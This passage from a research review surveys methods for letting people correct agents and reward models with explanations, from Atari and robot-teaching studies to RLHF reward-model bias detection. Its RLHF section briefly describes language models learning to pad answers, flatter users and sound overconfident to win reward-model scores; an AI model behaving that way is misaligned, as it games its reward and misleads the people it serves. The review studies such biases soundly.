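The invariance loss uses the marks. It measures how much the agent's values change when the unmarked part of the image becomes blurred:

L_I = (1/*g*) Σᵢ (1/|𝒜|) Σₐ | *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*fᵢ*(*s*), *a*) |

Here *fᵢ*(*s*) is the *i*-th blurred copy, *g* is the number of copies and |𝒜| is the number of actions. The feedback loss is L_A + 0.1 L_I, and the advantage loss is also computed for the blurred copies.

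Pixel-Taxi, one of the test tasks, is a grid in which a grey taxi has to take the right passenger to a black square. Suppose that the right passenger is red and stands to the east, while a blue passenger stands to the north. The taxi drives north. The trainer calls this bad and marks the taxi, the red passenger and the destination, so the blue passenger becomes blurred. With invented values, and only four moves to choose from, the agent's estimates might be these:

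| Move | Value in the original image | Value in the blurred copies |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| East | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| South | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| West | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The agent values north most in the original image, so the advantage loss is 0.60 − (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.15. It values east most in the blurred copies, so the loss there is zero. The value of north differs by 0.40 between the original and the blurred copies, and the other values are the same, so the invariance loss is 0.40 / 4 = 0.10.

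The plain judgement lowers the value of driving north in this situation, but the agent might learn only to avoid this move from this square. The invariance loss also penalises it for reacting to the blue passenger. Both losses are needed, because the agent could satisfy the invariance loss alone by raising the value of north to 0.60 in the blurred copies.

EXPAND treats a judgement as advice about the action itself, regardless of how the agent was behaving at the time, and stores it for reuse. This fits poorly with the dog experiment. If a trainer praises a detour because it improves on earlier behaviour, EXPAND keeps training the agent to prefer the detour to every other action, even after the agent has found a better path.

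### Simulated users and three students

Guan and colleagues ran most of their tests with a simulated user. It took its judgements from a fully trained agent and its boxes from hand-written rules, such as marking the ball and both paddles in Pong. Its standards never changed, so these tests could not show the problem with praise. The researchers compared EXPAND with two methods that used the same kind of judgements without marks. One was DQN-TAMER, in which Arakawa and colleagues had combined TAMER with learning from the game's rewards. The other was EXPAND's own algorithm without the marks.

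| Task | Result of adding marks |
|---|---|
| Pixel-Taxi and Pong | Near-optimal play with 35% less experience and feedback |
| Enduro (shortened) | A score above 60 after 80,000 samples of play, against 120,000 for DQN-TAMER |
| Asterix | Clearly higher scores than both methods |
| Montezuma's Revenge (first room) | Higher scores than DQN-TAMER, but about the same as judgements alone |

Blurring or cropping whole images without regard to the marks did not help and made some results worse, so the benefit came from knowing where to blur. Guan and colleagues also tried adding a loss that trained the agent's attention to match the marked regions, much as others had done with classifiers, but this agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks. The researchers suspect that matching the marks conflicted with collecting rewards, and that such a loss may not suit reinforcement learning,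 where training is less stable.

In a much smaller trial with people, three graduate students trained agents on Enduro for at most 30 minutes, and the researchers ran each method three times. The students gave 2,405 pieces of feedback on average with plain judgements and 2,026 with marks, which is 16% fewer, yet the agents trained with marks learned significantly better. This suggests that marking objects takes little effort when software has already found them. But three runs of one game with three students are weak evidence about trainers in general, and Enduro's cars and lanes are easy to detect and to judge.

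### "You should have done this"

Trainers can also say what would have been better. In *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, Karalus and Lindner (2021) let the trainer add one of two kinds of comment to a negative judgement. If an agent in a small maze turns left when the goal is straight ahead, the trainer can name a better action ("you should have gone forward") or a situation that would have justified the turn ("turning left would have been right if the goal had been on your left").

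Either comment gives TAMER a second training example. The original judgement teaches it to predict −1 for turning left here. The comment about the action teaches it to predict 1 for going forward here, and the comment about the situation teaches it to predict 1 for turning left in the imagined maze. The loss is the sum of the two prediction errors and a third term:

max( 0, cos( *E*(*s*, *a*), *E*(*s*′, *a*′) ) )

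*E* is the network's internal representation of a state and an action, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the state and action in the trainer's comment. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, so this term pushes the representations of the bad example and its good counterpart apart.

Karalus and Lindner tested both kinds of comment with a simulated user in three standard tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and finding the goal in a maze. Naming a better action sped up learning, mostly early in training, and still helped when feedback was less frequent or sometimes wrong. Naming a better situation helped less and worked poorly in some tasks, especially when feedback was unreliable. They suggest that the agent can use a better action the next time it is in the same state, but may not know how to reach a better situation.

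To test whether any extra example would help as much as the comments, the researchers had the simulated user supply correct but unrelated examples. These helped less. However, this comparison also left out the term that pushes examples apart, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the relevance of the examples and how much from the contrast.

The more successful comment, "You should have gone forward", is barely an explanation because it supplies the right answer, which makes it label feedback. Only the comment about the situation gives anything like a reason. Karalus and Lindner did not measure how much effort either kind of comment takes. Describing an alternative situation seems harder, and they suggest letting people do it by dragging objects on the screen.

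### Giving a reason for a preference

Much recent work asks people to compare two clips of behaviour instead of judging single actions. A reward model *r* scores the clips, and the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred) = exp *r*(A) / ( exp *r*(A) + exp *r*(B) )

Training adjusts the scores to fit the person's choices. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so the person's reason for it may be even more useful here.

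In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) had the trainer mark the moments that decided their choice. The program computes which moments most affected the reward model's scores and penalises the model when these differ from the marked ones, much as Ross and colleagues did with their masks. This sped up learning in simulated robot tasks, again with a simulated user.

Reasons in ordinary language can protect a reward model against shortcuts. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward model can fit every choice using colour alone. If the person adds "because it is larger", the paper's method, ReCouPLe, turns this reason into a direction in the space where the model represents clips. It splits each clip's score into a part along that direction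 and a remainder. Only the part along that direction may explain the preference, and a penalty pushes the two clips' remainders to be equal.

For example, suppose the model gives the clip with the large red box a score of 0.76, of which 0.16 comes from the reason's direction and 0.60 from the remainder. The clip with the small blue box scores 0.08, all from the reason's direction. The model prefers the right clip, but mostly for the wrong reason, since 0.60 of the 0.68 gap lies outside the reason's direction. The penalty is (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36, which pushes the model to base its preference on size.

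Hwang and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which a robot arm should handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the colours were swapped for the test. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right clip after training on two tasks together. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training | Picking up (object positions) | Placing (object positions) | Picking up (images) | Pushing (images) |
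|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 60% | 82% | 17% | 67% |
| Reasons as an additional score to learn | 62% | 80% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe | 82% | 94% | 71% | 99% |

With images, the model that learned from preferences alone did much worse than guessing at picking up cubes, because it had learned to follow colour. Giving the model the reasons only as an additional score to learn made almost no difference when the input was object positions. With images, it raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points, compared with 32 to 54 for ReCouPLe, so how the model uses a reason matters a great deal. ReCouPLe still reached 78% at picking up cubes when only a quarter of the preferences came with reasons. But a program wrote all the preferences and reasons, and the reason in these tests was always the same correct statement about size.

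Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons from people, who also ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Their reward model learns to predict both the choice and the reasons. In a simulation of off-road driving, agents trained on the task reward alone reached the goal in 67.5% of attempts. Adding the learned reward raised this to 77.5%. Because the learned reward was trained on both choices and reasons, this comparison doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

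### Corrections in plain language for real robots

Researchers have recently begun to test such corrections on real robots. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model to turn a spoken-style correction into changes to a robot's list of features. The robot scores a movement by a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from particular objects. When a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX makes up to three kinds of change:

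- It adds a missing feature, here the distance from the laptop.
- It broadens a feature that is too narrow, so that the distance from the laptop becomes the distance from any electronic device.
- It removes features that don't matter, such as the distance from a bowl.

The person then demonstrates the task, and the robot learns from the demonstrations how much weight to give each feature. Dividing the work this way makes sense because a demonstration can have many explanations. If the person moves the arm around a laptop, the movement alone doesn't show whether they were avoiding the laptop, keeping close to the table or following a habit.

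The researchers compared FLEX with a method that can only add features. In a simple grid world, that method achieved the best possible reward, 1.00, when a feature was missing, but only 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. FLEX got higher rewards than the alternatives overall, including in tests with a robot arm. The researchers also used demonstrations on a real robot and corrections that people gave in their own words. This is closer to everyday use than testing with a simulated user who gives perfect reasons, but a language model has to infer what the person meant, and the person never sees the resulting list of features.

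The agent can also do some of the explaining. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports a user study in which a real robot arm named the feature it was unsure about before asking for demonstrations. SCoBots make decisions through concepts that people can read, so a trainer can look for mistakes in the agent's reasoning before giving feedback.

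## Does seeing what an agent has learned help people train it?

A trainer who only watches a reinforcement learning agent play may not notice when it does the right thing for the wrong reason, or know which situations it still cannot handle. Some systems therefore show the trainer the reasons for the agent's choices. Others show how it behaves in situations the trainer has not yet seen, which reveals what it has learned but not why it acts that way.

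### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

The readable concepts in SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, include the distance between a paddle and a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained them on nine Atari video games. Each agent has three layers:

1. **Objects.** The first layer turns the screen into a list of objects with their properties, such as position, size and colour.
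2. **Relations.** A set of functions written in advance computes relations from these properties, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. **Action.** A small neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions from these numbers. An algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests.

In a skiing game, for example, the tree steered right because the horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. A separate tool produced the object lists, so these experiments do not show how well the agents would cope with errors in recognising objects.

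In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and a simple program controls the agent's opponent. Delfosse and colleagues read the tree's tests for one moment of a game and found that the agent's move depended on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's. They then noticed that the program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The agent could therefore play well by using a shortcut, following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

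To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. They also trained a SCoBot with the opponent removed from its list of objects. Pong has three moving objects, so the vertical distance function normally gives three numbers, one for each pair. Without the opponent, it gives only the distance between the agent's paddle and the ball.

| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | Play with the opponent hidden |
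|---|---|---|
| Neural network that sees the screen | 16.4 | About as bad as random |
| SCoBot with all concepts | 17.2 | About as bad as random |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | Still able to play |

Random play scores −20.7 in ordinary Pong, close to the worst possible result. The correction removed the agent's dependence on the opponent without lowering its score in the ordinary game. Heat maps of the neural network had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looks sensible. These maps show which parts of the screen affect the output but not how the network combines them, so nobody could have found the shortcut from them.

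Others had suspected this shortcut before Delfosse and colleagues, who call it previously unknown. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reports that Pong agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball played no better than random against a human or a less consistent opponent. It suggests that the agents used the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents against a "lazy" opponent. With five of the six training methods, scores fell from between 5 and 20 to between −13 and −18. Only agents trained with the sixth, IMPALA, kept a positive score, which fell from 9 to 6. The weakness is therefore common, though not universal, among agents that learn from the screen.

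In the SCoBots experiments, the researchers simulated expert feedback themselves, by removing the concepts they considered unimportant in each game and writing extra rewards. They knew how the agents worked and could look up how the games worked. Nobody tested whether an ordinary player would find the problem in a decision tree.

Even these experts did not always improve the agent. In Boxing, it scored 69.0 with their guidance and 97.1 without it. In Skiing, they added a reward for getting closer to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. After they also rewarded speed, it scored −6,530, far better than the −23,004 it scored without guidance and not far from a human's −4,336. The SCoBots experiments show that readable concepts make some corrections easy, but not whether people who see the concepts train agents better than people who don't, because no group worked without them.

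### Showing teachers what a robot can and cannot do

Researchers have tested this question directly in learning from demonstration, where a person performs a task and the robot tries to generalise from the examples. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, measure how well a person teaches with two numbers. If *B* is the set of situations the robot should handle, *R* the set it does handle and *m* the number of demonstrations, then

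efficacy = |*R* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|  and  efficiency = efficacy / *m*

Suppose a robot is meant to reach a goal from 140 starting points. If it succeeds from 126 of them after six demonstrations, the teacher's efficacy is 0.9 and the efficiency is 0.15.

In Sena and Howard's first experiment, thirty people with no background in robotics or machine learning taught a small robot arm to move through a flat maze by guiding it by hand. Their median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback. It was 13.4% when, after each demonstration, a screen showed the robot's predicted path from every starting point, in green if it would succeed and red if it would fail. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next brought the median to 14%, which was not a significant further gain. Everyone taught under all three conditions, apparently in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

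A screen can't show every path for a more complicated task, so the second experiment let teachers watch the robot itself. The 36 participants worked at a plant nursery and, again, had no background in robotics or machine learning. They taught a large robot arm to pick plants out of a tray with 100 positions and drop them in a bin. Each person was in one of four groups and taught the robot in three sessions of up to 15 minutes.

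| What the teacher saw during a session | Mean efficiency | Demonstrations that added little | Positions neither shown nor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| The robot repeating the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| The robot picking a plant the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| The robot trying the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

Only the five fixed tests made a significant difference. Sena and Howard conclude that feedback helps teachers if it shows how well the robot generalises, and that novices cannot be expected to choose informative tests themselves. Replaying the last demonstration mainly helps people notice slips. Participants who saw replays never demonstrated on the wrong plant, while each of the other groups did so three or four times.

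Sena and Howard report efficiency gains of about 169% and 180% in their two experiments, but by their figures, efficiency was 1.7 and 1.8 times that of the comparison groups, a gain of about 70% to 80%. The most efficient group also left the most positions uncovered, so its robots could probably pick fewer plants. The feedback made each demonstration more useful but left time for fewer of them. Participants watched five attempts of about 25 seconds each after every demonstration, which took about two minutes each time in a 15-minute session.

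### Sampling successes and failures

Sena and Howard chose the test positions by hand, which is harder when a robot can be in many situations. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, let a program choose the examples. After each round of teaching, it simulates the learned policy from different starting points and sorts the runs into successes and failures. It then shows the teacher five runs with the same proportion of failures, rounding the number of failures up. If the robot fails from 30% of starting points, the teacher sees two failures and three successes.

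The 26 participants taught a simulated robot to reach one of two goals in a small grid world. They gave five demonstrations per round and stopped once the robot succeeded from more than 95% of starting points, or after ten rounds, though they could choose to continue. Both groups saw this percentage after each round, but one group saw the sampled runs while teaching and the other saw them only at the end. Both groups gave the same kind of feedback, so the difference between them comes from what they saw while teaching. The EluciDebug experiment with email-style messages could not separate the effect of what people saw from the effect of the kind of feedback they gave.

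Everyone who saw the sampled runs trained a robot that reached a goal from every starting point. In the other group, six people used all ten rounds, and four of them still did not manage this. Those who saw the runs also needed significantly fewer demonstrations and had higher teaching efficiency. One participant who did not see the runs reported giving up because the percentage had stopped changing. Unlike the percentage, the sampled runs show a teacher where the robot is going wrong.

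To measure understanding, Gu and colleagues asked people to predict the robot's next move from five random positions and which goal it would reach from another five.

| Correct predictions out of five | Runs shown only at the end | Runs shown while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, after the first round | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Next move, after the last round | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Final goal, after the first round | 1.9 | 3.3 |
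| Final goal, after the last round | 3.9 | 4.8 |

All four differences between the groups are significant, although a processing error removed six people from the results on goals. The group that saw the runs did not feel they understood the robot better. They were also no more certain of their predictions overall, only of the final goal after the last round. They had just watched the policy they were asked to predict, so the test partly measures what they remembered.

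The performance measure was also weak, because it counted a run as a success if it ended at any goal that the teacher had demonstrated. Teachers were supposed to prefer one goal and use the other only when the first was too far away, so a robot could score 100% and still go to the wrong one. The participants were university staff and students, and most rated their experience with robotics and with machine learning at 4 or more out of 7, so they were not typical novices. People with less technical knowledge might gain more from the examples because they have more to learn, or less because they don't know how to respond to them.

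Seeing an agent's behaviour can also help people who are not training it. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) had an agent teach people its preferences by showing them selected routes, such as a detour around mud. The agent then asked them to predict its route in a new situation and gave them more examples if they were wrong. This reduced the reward lost through wrong predictions, measured by the agent's own reward function, by 43% compared with a baseline. The agent's policy stayed fixed, so the study did not test whether people who could predict the agent's routes better would also train it better.

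### Naming what the robot is unsure about

The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* names the feature it is unsure about, which it finds by comparing the demonstrations it already has. Suppose a person carries a coffee cup across a table several times, always keeping it upright but passing a laptop at very different distances. The steady angle suggests that the person cares about keeping the cup upright. The varying distance could mean that the person doesn't care about the distance or wasn't paying attention to it, so the robot asks about it.

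Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Each also gave demonstrations without guidance and after watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward function, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst movements in the test set. The reward function improved by 0.021 after the robot's explanation, but got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot.

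Watching the robot therefore did not help here, although it had helped Gu and colleagues' participants. A likely reason is that people here saw only one movement, which may not have revealed the problem, whereas Gu and colleagues showed several runs, including failures. That explanation fits Sena and Howard's finding about replays.

The improvement from the explanation is small, and part of it probably comes from the learning algorithm. When the robot had named a feature, the algorithm treated the new demonstrations as mainly about that feature and weighted them accordingly. It could not do this in the other two conditions because it had no information about what people were attending to. The researchers also made sure the robot always named the right feature, and reminded participants of all four goals of the task beforehand. In practice, the robot could ask about the wrong feature, and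 a person might never have considered the right one.

### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

People often believe that a robot is learning when it isn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responsiveness led people to adjust their timing and exaggerate their demonstrations. A trainer who relies on such signs may keep correcting a robot that isn't learning from the corrections. Feedback can also make an agent worse, and a trainer who expects it to help may not notice.

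Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (*Assessing Policy Updates*, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good update from a bad one. They recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280. Participants watched an agent move around a grid where it gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step. In each of five rounds, they replaced the moves they disagreed with. The system then proposed whichever of a small set of pre-trained agents agreed with the most corrections so far.

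Three of the four groups then saw the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where its members had given feedback, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two agents' scores differed most ("salient contrast"). The control group was only told that the agent had changed and had to accept the new version. In the control group, the update improved the agent's average score over 18 boards in only 65% of cases, so trainers had good reason to check.

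When an update had made the agent worse on average, only 42.0% of people who saw the original board recognised this, fewer than if they had guessed, compared with 72.7% of those who saw the most revealing board. But when the agent had improved on the original board, 89.8% of people who saw that board recognised this, compared with 77.7% of those who saw the most revealing board. An update can fix the mistake a trainer pointed out but cause others elsewhere, and a replay of the same situation shows only the fix.

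Being able to reject bad updates also led to better agents. The final agents averaged 9.77 points over the 18 boards in the salient-contrast group, 9.02 in the group that saw random boards and 8.11 in the control group. The comparison with the control group is partly unfair, since its members couldn't reject updates. Participants could earn a bonus by playing a last round themselves or letting their agent play. In the salient-contrast group, those who chose the agent had better agents than those who did not, but this was not the case in the other groups.

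As with Gu and colleagues' participants, what helped people make better decisions did not necessarily make them feel better informed. Overall satisfaction with the displays did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the original board gave the highest ratings for how well the display showed the effect of their feedback, 5.06 out of 7 compared with 4.55 for salient contrast.

The best display would be hard to build outside an experiment. To find the board where the two agents differ most, the system must score them using the reward function that represents what the person wants. Solomon and colleagues defined that function themselves and told participants the points. A system still learning someone's preferences doesn't have it. It could look for boards where the agents act differently, but some of those differences might not matter to the person.

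The task was also designed to make the agent's mistakes easy to spot, and the system switched between ready-made agents instead of training one on the feedback. The online sample is by far the largest of the studies here and did not consist of experts, which makes the finding about harmful updates fairly convincing for simple games. A person can take in a whole run in a grid at a glance, but comparing two versions of a household robot would take much longer, and time spent watching can take time away from teaching, as in the nursery experiment.

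## Can explanations help correct the rewards that train language models?

Developers train chatbots on comparisons much like the ones robot trainers make between two clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method of the same name in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people which of two answers to the same request they prefer, and train a reward model to predict these choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Today this is one of several training stages, and it mainly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to write as rules.

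A person's choice between two answers doesn't show why they made it. If people often choose the longer answer because it is more complete, a reward model can predict many of their choices from length alone, and a language model trained on its rewards then learns to pad its answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Most methods for finding and correcting such biases are automatic, and only a few studies have let people correct them.

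### Tracing a bad answer to the comparisons behind it

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the training comparisons that led a bad answer to score highly. In one example, a user asks what to wear to look professional for a job interview at a relaxed coffee shop, and the model suggests leggings and a cropped sweater. The method found a comparison about comfortable trousers, in which the preferred answer recommended leggings, and one about interviews, in which the preferred answer suggested seeing a stylist.

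The reward model turns a request and an answer into a list of features, φ, and its score is a weighted sum of them. For each training comparison *i*, the program computes the difference *dᵢ* between the features of the preferred answer and those of the rejected one. Training raises the score of these differences, so an answer whose features are a mixture of them should also score highly. The program looks for weights *ωᵢ* that satisfy

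φ(bad answer) = Σᵢ *ωᵢ dᵢ*, with every *ωᵢ* ≥ 0 and Σᵢ *ωᵢ* = 1

Checking every possible set of comparisons would take too long, so the method adds them one at a time, starting with those closest to the bad answer, until some mixture fits.

Suppose there are only two features, one for stylish casual clothes and one for dressing for an occasion, and the bad answer has the values (0.6, 0.5). The numbers and the party question in this table are invented.

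| Training comparison | Difference *dᵢ* | Distance from bad answer | Weight *ωᵢ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to wear to a party | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Comfortable trousers | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| What to wear to an interview | (0.0, 0.8) | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The party comparison is nearest to the bad answer but does not match it exactly, and no mixture of the first two comparisons does either. A mixture of all three does, since 0.5 × (0.7, 0.5) + 0.25 × (1.0, 0.2) + 0.25 × (0.0, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.5). If the reward model weights the features by 2 and 1, the three differences score 1.9, 2.2 and 0.8. Mixing those scores in the same proportions gives 1.7, which is also the bad answer's score. If no mixture matches exactly, the program uses the mixture nearest to the bad answer.

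This arithmetic accounts for the score, but it does not show that the answer would have scored lower without these comparisons, or that any of them is wrong. Leggings are a reasonable suggestion for someone who wants comfortable trousers, so a reviewer would probably leave that comparison unchanged.

Liu and colleagues therefore run the reward model's training in reverse on the comparisons for a while, so that it predicts those choices less confidently, instead of deleting the comparisons and starting again. They then train the language model on the reward model's new scores, but only for the requests it had answered badly, and penalise it for changing its answers to the others.

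People's only part in this was to sort 50 answers into good and bad to set a cut-off. A second reward model then used the cut-off to label 500 answers, 24% to 29% of them as bad. Nobody reviewed or corrected the comparisons that the program found, which made up about 2% of the training set.

The researchers tested the method on chat and summarisation with three language models, the largest being Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the models' answers to those of a version trained only to follow instructions in 67% to 71% of cases before the correction and 73% to 80% after it. The penalty for changing other answers was essential. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the corrected model to the uncorrected one.

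| Version | On requests it had answered badly | On all 500 requests |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 73–81% | 69–75% |
| Without the penalty | 84–92% | 32–46% |

Without the penalty, the corrected model was worse overall than the original, because fixing the bad answers made many good ones worse. The experiments also did not test unlearning randomly chosen comparisons, so some of the gain may come from the extra training on failed requests rather than from the explanation. The method is too slow to respond to a user's complaints during a conversation, and Liu and colleagues name doing so as a goal for later work.

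### Putting a reward model's preferences into words

Other methods describe in words what a reward model rewards, then check the description by editing answers. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), one language model proposes features that might raise the score, and others rewrite answers to add or remove one feature at a time. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average score while a strong language model, standing in for a human judge, prefers the answers without it. The search found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. It found this bias by chance, after a typing error in one sampled answer led the program to propose spelling mistakes, then repeated words and finally extra spaces.

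He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, also use the results to correct the reward model. Their explainer is a language model that reads a request and two answers, one of which the reward model scored higher, and lists behaviours that may account for the difference. The program tests each behaviour in both directions:

1. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scored answer and changes as little else as possible. The score should rise.
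2. It removes the behaviour from the higher-scored answer. The score should fall.

For the question "Why can cattle fly?", one behaviour proposed to explain the scores was answering directly before giving context. The lower-scored answer began with general facts about cattle and said they have wings. When the program added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03, even though the answer still said cattle have wings. Removing the direct opening from the higher-scored answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. The explanation passed both tests, but the added sentence also made the answer's facts clearer, so that edit did not test directness alone.

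The researchers first train the explainer to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o, then to favour explanations that passed both tests over ones that did not. The second step raised the share that passed both from 25–40% to 38–48%, depending on the models involved. GPT-4o alone reached 35–38%. About a quarter would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random, so the explanations contain real information, but more than half still fail at least one test.

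To find biases, He and colleagues kept only explanations that passed both tests and came from cases where the reward model disagreed with a human choice. For one reward model, another language model grouped these explanations into six patterns, including padding, prestigious wording and precise statements of uncertainty. For example, "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" has the same content as "You can expect around 70% accuracy" but sounds more expert.

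The correction resembles CAIPI's counterexamples. GPT-4o added a pattern to answers that people had rejected and checked that the preferred answers were still better. The researchers then trained the reward models on the new pairs. For comparison, they trained the same reward models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives scores on two tests of resistance to misleading features.

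| Test | Reward model | Original | More ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench | FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| | RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| | Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | FsfairX | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| | RM-Mistral | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| | Skywork | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On the first test, ordinary data alone achieved 60% to 71% of the gain. On the second, the targeted data produced most of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. The reward models' general ability to judge answers changed by less than two points. He and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected scores. The loop was automatic, and people contributed only the preference labels they had given earlier.

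### Finding out what the preference data reward

A reward model may also faithfully reproduce something undesirable in the data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for this in the comparisons themselves. They turn both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates its effect on people's choices:

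P(A preferred) = σ(*α* + *βⱼzⱼ* + *γℓ*)

Here *zⱼ* is how much more answer A has of feature *j* than the other answer, *ℓ* is the difference in their lengths, *α* is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Including *ℓ* separates the effect of a feature from the effect of length.

People's preferences conflicted across seven datasets. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, and a reward model trained on both would get contradictory signals.

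In one dataset, some annotators explained in writing why they chose an answer. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these reasons with the active features. It found that 60.4% matched at least one active feature, while 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. This is moderately good evidence that the features reflect what people had in mind, though the method detects correlations and people's stated reasons can be wrong.

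The researchers then relabelled the harmful LMArena examples in which voters had preferred an answer to a refusal. This improved the resulting reward model's safety score by 37% without reducing its overall performance. This correction differs from removing a shortcut because the voters may really have disliked the refusals, and the developers overruled them.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses preference data into a short list of written principles. Such a list may help people spot annotators' biases or let developers adapt a model to an individual's preferences.

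### Letting people correct the inferred reasons

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, people choosing between options also say which features mattered to them. If someone picks a mushroom for its colour and shape, the method can infer that its weight may not matter to them.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, show people the reasons a model has inferred from their choices and let them edit those reasons. A language model first writes reasons for choosing various options and condenses them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and action for films. After each choice, the program shows the three dimensions on which the two options differ most, each with a guess at the person's preference, such as "love" or "indifferent". One group could accept or remove each guess, and another could change it on a five-level scale.

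The program averages these answers into a profile θ̄, a list with one number per dimension, and finds the preference weights θ that minimise

− Σ log P(choice) + (λ/2) |θ|² + (μ/2) |θ − θ̄|²

The first term fits the weights to the choices, the second keeps them small, and the third pulls them towards what the person said. When μ = 0, the edits have no effect.

In the experiments, 450 participants judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, making 20 choices each. Limiting the model to the ten dimensions improved its predictions of other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with limiting it to ten random dimensions. This improvement needed no feedback on the reasons. The next table shows what people's edits added.

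| Type of edit | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove each guess | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Change the level of each guess | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The edits helped most when the program had few choices to learn from, and the difference shrank as the number of choices grew. Word feedback similarly helped EluciDebug's users when they had few labelled messages.

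Participants in every group preferred the summaries based on their edits, including the film group whose edits did not improve accuracy. The two results are not for exactly the same model, because participants saw summaries made with settings fixed in advance, while the researchers chose the settings for the accuracy figures afterwards. Even so, people's approval of a description of their tastes is weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

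Of the studies on inferred preferences here, this one gives the clearest evidence that people's corrections can help, but its participants were not comparing chatbot answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their dimensions on chatbot answers only without participants. In that test, 15 dimensions captured 6% of the variation between options, compared with 15% to 17% in the other domains, so a short list of reasons may leave out much of what distinguishes one chatbot answer from another.

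### Do a model's arguments help the people who judge answers?

Raters can also read explanations before they give a label, such as a model's critique of an answer or its argument for one verdict. They still give only a label and do not correct the model's reasons.

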